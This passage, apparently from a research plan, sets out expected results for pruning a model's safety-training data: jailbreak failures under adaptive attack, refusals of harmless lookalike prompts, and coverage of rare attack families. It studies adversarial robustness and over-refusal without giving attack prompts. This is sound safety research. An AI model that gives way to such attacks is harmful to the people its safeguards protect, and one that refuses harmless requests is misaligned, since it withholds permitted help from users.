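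| Failures under adaptive attack | Rise about as little as on fixed prompts | Rise more than on fixed prompts |
| Refusals of harmless lookalikes | Hardly change | Rise, or stay level only because more attacks succeed |
| Coverage rule compared with random selection | Little difference | Clearly fewer failures on rare families |

The rare families provide the most direct test of pruning, because the full pool contains examples of them and the subset may not. If even the full-data model often failed on the held-out families, the pool would lack something that no selection rule could supply, and those failures would be weak evidence about pruning.
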